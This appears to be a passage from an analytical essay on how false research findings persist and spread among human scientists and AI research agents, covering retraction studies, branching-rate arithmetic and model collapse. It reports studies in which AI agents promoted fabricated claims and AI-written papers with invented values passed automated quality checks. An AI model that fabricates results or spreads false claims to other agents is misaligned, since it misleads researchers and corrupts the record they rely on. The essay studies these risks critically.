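LaCroix and colleagues assume in their model that anyone who learns of a retraction drops the false belief completely. People in experiments on corrected misinformation usually keep some of it, so the model probably understates how much false beliefs persist. On the other hand, the model leaves out journals and search engines, which can alert many people at once. LaCroix and colleagues point out that a source connected to everyone should eventually eliminate the false belief if it never stopped announcing the retraction.

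The model predicts that famous findings should be easier to retract, because a retraction spreads best among people who already know the finding. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested this prediction in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*. They compared each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with papers from the same year, journal and discipline that had received exactly the same number of citations by the year of the retraction.

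Over the next five years, the most cited papers lost the most citations. This was almost inevitable because they had more expected citations to lose, so the team also measured the loss as a proportion of expected citations. By this measure, papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost more than those with one to eight (P = 0.03), but the middle group did not differ significantly from either. Highly cited papers also attracted more online attention around the time of retraction.

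The prediction therefore has moderate support, but the mechanism remains uncertain. Coverage of famous retractions by journalists and bloggers would produce the same pattern even if no scientist told a colleague about them.

A false claim can also survive among AI agents through the articles they publish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, gave each agent a private memory and access to a shared set of searchable web pages, then told some agents to promote a fabricated claim. Whenever an ordinary agent accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that the others could find. In the worst case, 96% of the ordinary agents accepted the claims.

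The researchers then removed the promoters but left the articles and memories in place, and acceptance barely declined. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions taken beforehand, at best reducing acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. The study used short factual claims and did not test journal retractions. But an archive of agent-written papers would also keep a false result available long after its source had stopped promoting it.

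### When faster research makes the damage worse

Agents can finish a study much sooner than people can, and those in AgentRxiv took about an hour and a half per paper. Whether this makes a false finding more dangerous depends on how many new works each affected work leads to in the next research cycle. Call this average b, and suppose that a correction arrives after n cycles and stops all further reuse. Starting from one affected work, the total is:

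1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ

The values of b in the table are invented for illustration. Three yearly cycles is a reasonable wait for a correction in human research, because Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, found a mean of 1,045 days from publication to retraction for 25,480 articles, although the median was only 640. The weekly cycles represent agents whose false result is corrected in under three months.

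| b | Total after three yearly cycles | Total after twelve weekly cycles | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 387 | none |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5 |

When b is 1.5, the agents produce almost 50 times as many affected works as the human researchers, even though the correction arrives 13 times sooner. When b is 0.8, the extra cycles add fewer than two works, because each generation is smaller than the one before and the total can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5. Faster research is therefore dangerous mainly when b is above 1.

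Checking sources before using them lowers b. If checks prevent 40% of reuse, b falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and the twelve-week total falls from 387 to 7.5. Without the checks, the correction would have to arrive within three weeks to keep the total that low. Preventing just over a third of reuse would bring b below 1.

Growth at a constant rate of 1.5 cannot last. If the agents waited 1,045 days for a correction, the formula would give a 27-digit number of affected works. In practice, b would fall as researchers ran out of related questions or noticed that nothing based on the finding worked.

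A low b also gives only partial protection, because it limits the damage from each false finding but not the number of false findings. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) analyze that number using Little's law, from the study of queues. Under this law, the average number of people waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If researchers publish 1,000 false findings a year and each one survives for three years, about 3,000 are in circulation at any time.

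Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that AI speeds up the production of convincing results more than it speeds up checking, because checking needs independent data and people. They assume that belief in a false finding decays exponentially after publication, and say they have not derived this. Their pessimism about checking may not apply to studies run entirely in code, where one agent could repeat another's experiment with similar effort.

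### Attempts to measure b

Nobody has measured b for research agents. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) came closest in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, where they connected six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and gave one a false answer. That agent directly misled an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four, and 1.67 with five.

The design of the test determined these numbers, including the apparent rise of b above 1 as the network becomes denser. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability and saw its neighbour's false answer labelled as 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source with the higher figure, or reported being unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources had a stated reliability below 80%, so a third of the agents exposed to the false answer adopted it.

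The full runs also show why b above 1 does not always lead to runaway growth. When each agent had five neighbours, the false answer reached only a third of the other agents, because at most two of those agents had sources weak enough for it to mislead them.

Reducing contact between agents would lower b in this set-up but would also give them fewer chances to correct one another. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent's independent opinion is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

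Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports a similar measure for groups of six agents answering general-knowledge questions. It was 1.08 without safeguards and 0.81 when the system checked claims and isolated unreliable agents. Jamshidi calculated it from a formula for how likely agents are to adopt each other's claims, rather than by counting the claims they adopted. For agents arranged in a ring without safeguards, the formula gave 0.86, which should mean that false claims die out, but the rate of unsupported claims rose by 18% between the first and last rounds. New mistakes could explain some of the rise, but the measure is not a reliable guide to whether errors will grow.

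Citation records might provide an estimate of b for human research. In *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) fitted an epidemic model to the citation histories of well-cited physics papers. But many citations do not rely on the cited finding, so counting them all would overestimate b.

It is also unclear whether b stays the same along a chain. Retraction Watch's *How much does a retracted result pollute the field?* (2016) reports that the retracted *Nature* result on cell death typically spread no further than the papers that cited it directly. By contrast, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports more harm to papers further from the retracted one. If b falls at each step, the totals in the table are too high for long chains.

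### How much faster correction could help

If b is above 1, a shorter wait for correction could prevent a lot of damage. Joëts and Mignon modelled how editorial policies might shorten it. They start with a number of papers that deserve retraction and describe how quickly journals remove them:

dZ/dt = −(Z − K) ÷ T

Z is the number of papers not yet retracted, T is the expected time to retraction, and K is the number of papers that persist more or less indefinitely. Joëts and Mignon set K at 5% of the starting number because 5% of retractions took longer than the 95th percentile. This is true by definition of almost any data, so it isn't evidence of how many bad papers survive. Their data also include only papers that journals eventually retracted.

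They then simulated a 30% reduction in data problems, which they describe as the effect of greater data transparency. The time needed to halve the number of unretracted papers fell from 645 to 570 days for authors in the Americas and from 2,204 to 1,948 days in the humanities and social sciences. Both reductions are about 12%, and so are the ones for Europe and the other three groups of fields. The model evidently applies one estimated effect everywhere, so the similar reductions across fields don't show that greater transparency would work in each of them.

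A 12% reduction would help human researchers a little. For agents working in weekly cycles, it would shorten the average wait from about 149 cycles to 131, which would still be far too long if b were above 1.

### Chauhan's amplification index

Chauhan models a bias that can arise without fraud. The "null result gap" is the share of hypotheses that published papers present as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be 92% and the second to be 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that replicated in a large project, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These gaps may be somewhat too large, because a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false.

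An AI system that reads such a literature could widen the gap in three ways. A search for a hypothesis tends to return supporting papers, because papers often describe null results in different words. The system may then turn mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer may rate the confident version higher.

The mechanism is plausible, and the AutoResearchClaw test showed something like its last step, when papers with invented values met a quality threshold. Chauhan also points out that one system's paper may then cite another's as independent confirmation even though both relied on the same published studies. The citations can look like replication even if none of the papers contains a fabricated result.

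Chauhan's numbers are much less well supported than the mechanism. Chauhan assigns multipliers of 1.4 to retrieval, 1.3 to writing and 1.2 to evaluation, which multiply to 2.18. Chauhan acknowledges that these values are assumptions loosely based on other research. More cautious values give a product of 1.52 or 1.33.

The retrieval multiplier is based partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. That difference already includes publication bias, so using it here counts the bias twice. The evaluation multiplier is based on AI judges' preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, neither of which is a preference for positive results. Chauhan also defines every multiplier as at least 1, which rules out a system that narrows the gap between positive and null results by deliberately searching for null results.

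Chauhan calculates the index in two ways. The first follows the definition, which is the product of the multipliers, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18. The second multiplies that product by the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22, and Chauhan uses the same symbol for both results. The second result cannot be the size of the widened gap, because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the index is not a probability and interprets 1.22 as a sign of saturation.

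The limit is lower than 1. If 36% of psychology's findings hold up, the gap could not exceed 0.64 even if every published result were positive. It could therefore grow by at most 14%, far less than double.

Applying the multipliers to the odds of a positive result would make more sense. A 92% share means odds of 11.5 to 1, and multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%. The gap would then grow only from 0.56 to 0.60. The same multipliers would have a larger effect on a less one-sided literature, raising a 60% share of positive results to 77%.

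### Model collapse

Chauhan compares the reuse of AI-written papers to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each new model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare material can gradually disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 reports an unusual result, and each model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents contains the result, in which case later models cannot recover it. Chauhan suggests that in science the lost material would be null results, failed replications and caveats.

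Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that model collapse does not occur if developers add model-written text to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it. Adding text is closer to how a scientific literature grows, since old papers remain available.

Later research is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which models still collapsed when trained on a mix of real and model-written data, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also lists regularly adding real data as a remedy, along with keeping the old data.

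Model collapse differs from the spread of a fraud because it is a loss of variety during training, whereas a false finding can pass between agents that nobody retrains. Keeping the original papers would preserve rare findings, but also fabricated ones. To counter a fraudulent finding, fresh data would need to come from a new experiment that tests it.
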